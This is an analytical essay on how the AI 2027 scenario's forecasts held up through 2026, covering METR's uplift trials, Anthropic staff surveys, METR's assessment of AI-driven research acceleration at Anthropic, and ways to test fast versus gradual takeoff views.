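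The regrading changed the authors' forecasts very little. Kokotajlo calculated that at 75% of the scenario's speed, AI companies would reach an "automated coder" in mid-2027. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The calculation led him to move his forecast for that milestone one month earlier. He gave much more weight to his other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

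### The survey as a second yardstick

A pace multiplier shows how far a scenario was from reality but not how hard the prediction was. AI Digest's 2025 survey helps in judging the difficulty because it recorded what a few hundred other people expected for some of the same outcomes.

The scenario's forecast and the survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified were both too high. Since people with many different views made the same mistake, the scenario's error is weak evidence against its account of AI research.

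The scenario did better on revenue. Its forecast for OpenAI was about 10% too low, while the survey's median for three companies combined was about half the true total. OpenAI accounted for 77% of the starting figure on the survey page. If respondents expected that share to hold, they expected OpenAI's revenue to be about $12 billion, compared with the scenario's $18 billion and an actual figure of about $20 billion. This is the strongest evidence from 2025 in the scenario's favor, because most informed people expected lower revenue.

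The comparison is slightly unfair to the respondents because the scenario came out ten weeks after the survey closed, in a year when AI companies' revenue was growing very fast. The two sets of forecasts also weren't independent, since Lifland and Dean worked on both and some respondents probably follow their writing.

### What the 17% for uplift measures

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected in 2026 that the 65% gave too much weight to things like benchmark scores and data centers. He argued that the most important component was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research, because an explosion in AI progress depends on it. He wrote that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted.

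The 17% figure can't literally mean 17% of the predicted uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so if the scenario had predicted 1.3, 17% of that would be 0.22, and AI would have been making research more than four times slower. Lifland replied that uplift was progressing "17% slower" than predicted, but this doesn't fit either, because it would imply a multiplier of 0.83 and the August update describes uplift's multiplier as much lower than the others.

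Kokotajlo's explanation makes sense of the number. When they wrote the scenario, the authors thought AI was already speeding up research more than it was. They later lowered that starting estimate, but the grading still measures progress from the original one. Invented figures show what happens:

| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| Revised estimate of reality | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

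The latest estimate of uplift is 0.03 above the scenario's starting value, which is 17% of the 0.18 gain the scenario predicted. Measured from its actual starting value, estimated uplift has risen by 0.13, or 72% of the predicted gain. The 17% therefore measures how far along the scenario's original path the latest estimate lies, not the share of the predicted uplift that AI delivered or the rate at which uplift grew.

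If uplift starts 0.10 lower than in the scenario but rises just as fast, by 0.02 a month in this example, it stays five months behind. Treating 0.17 as a speed instead stretches the 21 months before the takeoff to more than ten years. Newman was still right that the most relevant indicator was behind in early 2026 and that the overall figure hid this. He corrected his article after the exchange.

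All of these numbers were guesses, because measuring uplift requires knowing how fast the same people would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### Trials and staff surveys

METR ran randomized trials to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced open-source programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A second trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) published its results in February.

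| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Implied uplift in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The second trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but METR considers its results unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

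Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each, so the list takes 73 hours instead of 100. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial shows no effect. METR's results are therefore more likely to understate the speedup from AI than to overstate it, and the bias grows as AI gets more useful.

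Surveys are an imperfect way to measure coding uplift. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, heavy users of Claude Code at Anthropic gave a median uplift of 1.25 for a model from September 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median of 2, and a survey in spring 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average.

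In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the survey. It also cited its own finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but argue that the trend can still be informative. They track uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, which rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings. A constant exaggeration wouldn't produce such growth, but a change in who answered could, and the first survey covered only a small group of heavy users.

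Their August forecast extends this trend. Kokotajlo estimated that the current coding uplift is 2, that an automated coder's uplift would be 20, and that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The extra speed would have to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and would take 21 months, until May 2028.

None of this directly measures AI research as a whole. Kwa (2026) tried to bridge the gap using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. He found that every standard economic model he tried implied an uplift of more than 2 in researchers' total output. A simple version treats research as a mix of coding and other work, with coding contributing 40%:

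8^0.4 = 2.3

The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and the result falls to 4^0.4, or 1.7. Kwa acknowledges some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most informative evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Its researchers mainly looked at how fast the models were improving rather than how fast people worked.

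The researchers used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including results for unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

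Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the 80% figure. Similar figures can sound different depending on who reports them. In August, Anthropic had announced that AI's speedup of its research was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that announcement.

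Many people had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The AI 2027 team responded within days with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculates that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The team members all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to have, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a median estimate of around the end of 2028.

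This looks like a complete reversal of the February grade, but the two assessments measured different things. February's 17% rested on guesses about uplift in software research, while November's 1.7 is about AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. The scenario has an uplift of 1.9 in software research at the end of 2026. If software accounts for about half of progress, that would speed up the whole by only 1.45:

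1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45

The next table applies METR's 80% to several of its estimates and compares the results with that rough benchmark.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Speedup due to AI | Compared with the scenario's 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, low but unsurprising to METR | 1.24 | Behind |
| 1.4, when other developers' models are included | 1.32 | Behind |
| 1.9, main estimate | 1.72 | Ahead |
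| 3, high but unsurprising to METR | 2.6 | Far ahead |

The conclusion that real progress is ahead of the scenario therefore holds for METR's main estimate but not for its whole plausible range. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

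### Authors who grade themselves

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the scenario, chose which of its predictions to grade and decided how to combine the results. They also changed the list of indicators between the two gradings. These choices could bias the results even if made in good faith. In August, they and Halstead acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when they chose numbers for their new forecasting model, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

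The AI 2027 team published every prediction and its resolution in a spreadsheet, and its grading was not lenient. On uplift, the team kept its original starting estimate even though this led to by far its worst grade. An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was kinder. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September 2025 and called this remarkably close to the scenario's 85% for the summer. The team used a score of only 74.5% in its own grading. The review's higher figure appears to come from Anthropic running several attempts and choosing among them.

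Although they report individual results honestly, they still have to choose how to combine them, and the choice of average alone moved the February figure from 58% to 84%. Fixing the indicators and their weights in advance, and having someone else apply them, would solve most of this problem.

### Do rival views predict anything different?

A more serious objection is that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect gradual change forecast nearly the same things until AI research is automated. Most of the scenario's predictions for 2025 extended existing trends. Its disputed part begins in 2027, when AI does most of the research. A skeptic could have accepted every prediction for 2025 and still expected no takeoff, so the success of those predictions is weak evidence for the later ones. Arguing from accurate benchmark forecasts to a date for HLMI has the same weakness.

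Newman originally wrote that the two views' predictions would not diverge until much more powerful AI existed. Lifland replied that plenty of evidence would arrive before then, though perhaps none of it would be conclusive and people would need to interpret it carefully. He also noted that Newman himself had tried in his article to read current evidence as favoring one view or the other. Newman then changed his sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

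Some arithmetic supports both of them. If AI makes progress 10% faster for nine months, the world gets 9.9 months' worth of progress. Nobody could detect a difference of less than a month with indicators whose multipliers ranged from 0.17 to above 1. But if AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast for a year, the world gets about 20 months' worth, and a good index should show that. On these numbers, the 2025 results could hardly have distinguished the two views, but evidence from late 2026 can begin to.

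Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people invented. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Someone who expects gradual change can accept occasional jumps from such inventions. The fast view requires a speedup that grows as the models get better at research.

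Several observations could test for this before anyone has fully automated AI research:

- **Speedups too large for coding alone.** If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and the rest of the work stays the same, even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast. A reliable measurement well above that would mean AI was also speeding up other work, such as choosing experiments. Several measurements that level off near it would favor the gradual view.
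- **Differences between companies.** If AI causes the acceleration, companies that use more capable models internally should pull away from the others. If everyone speeds up equally, a shared cause such as a new training method is more likely.
- **Better experiments.** METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each programmer works either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding the ones where AI helps most.
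- **Growth on tests of long coding and research jobs.** Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, would give most weight to Anthropic's capability index. He thinks it probably includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and that those skills matter most for starting a feedback loop.

The fast view also implies that bottlenecks won't stop AI research from accelerating. If AI does the coding, researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and further gains in coding would then speed up research less and less. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

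Skeptics can help test the scenario by making dated predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers and will not substantially speed up software projects. It also rejects the scenario's prediction that by July 2027 a team could make a video game of 2025 quality in a month. These predictions test the scenario better than another benchmark record would, because the two sides expect different outcomes within about a year.

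Even here they agree more than their reputations suggest. The AI 2027 author who commented on the list agreed with most of it as a median forecast, including the prediction that AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has already made that prediction hard to defend.
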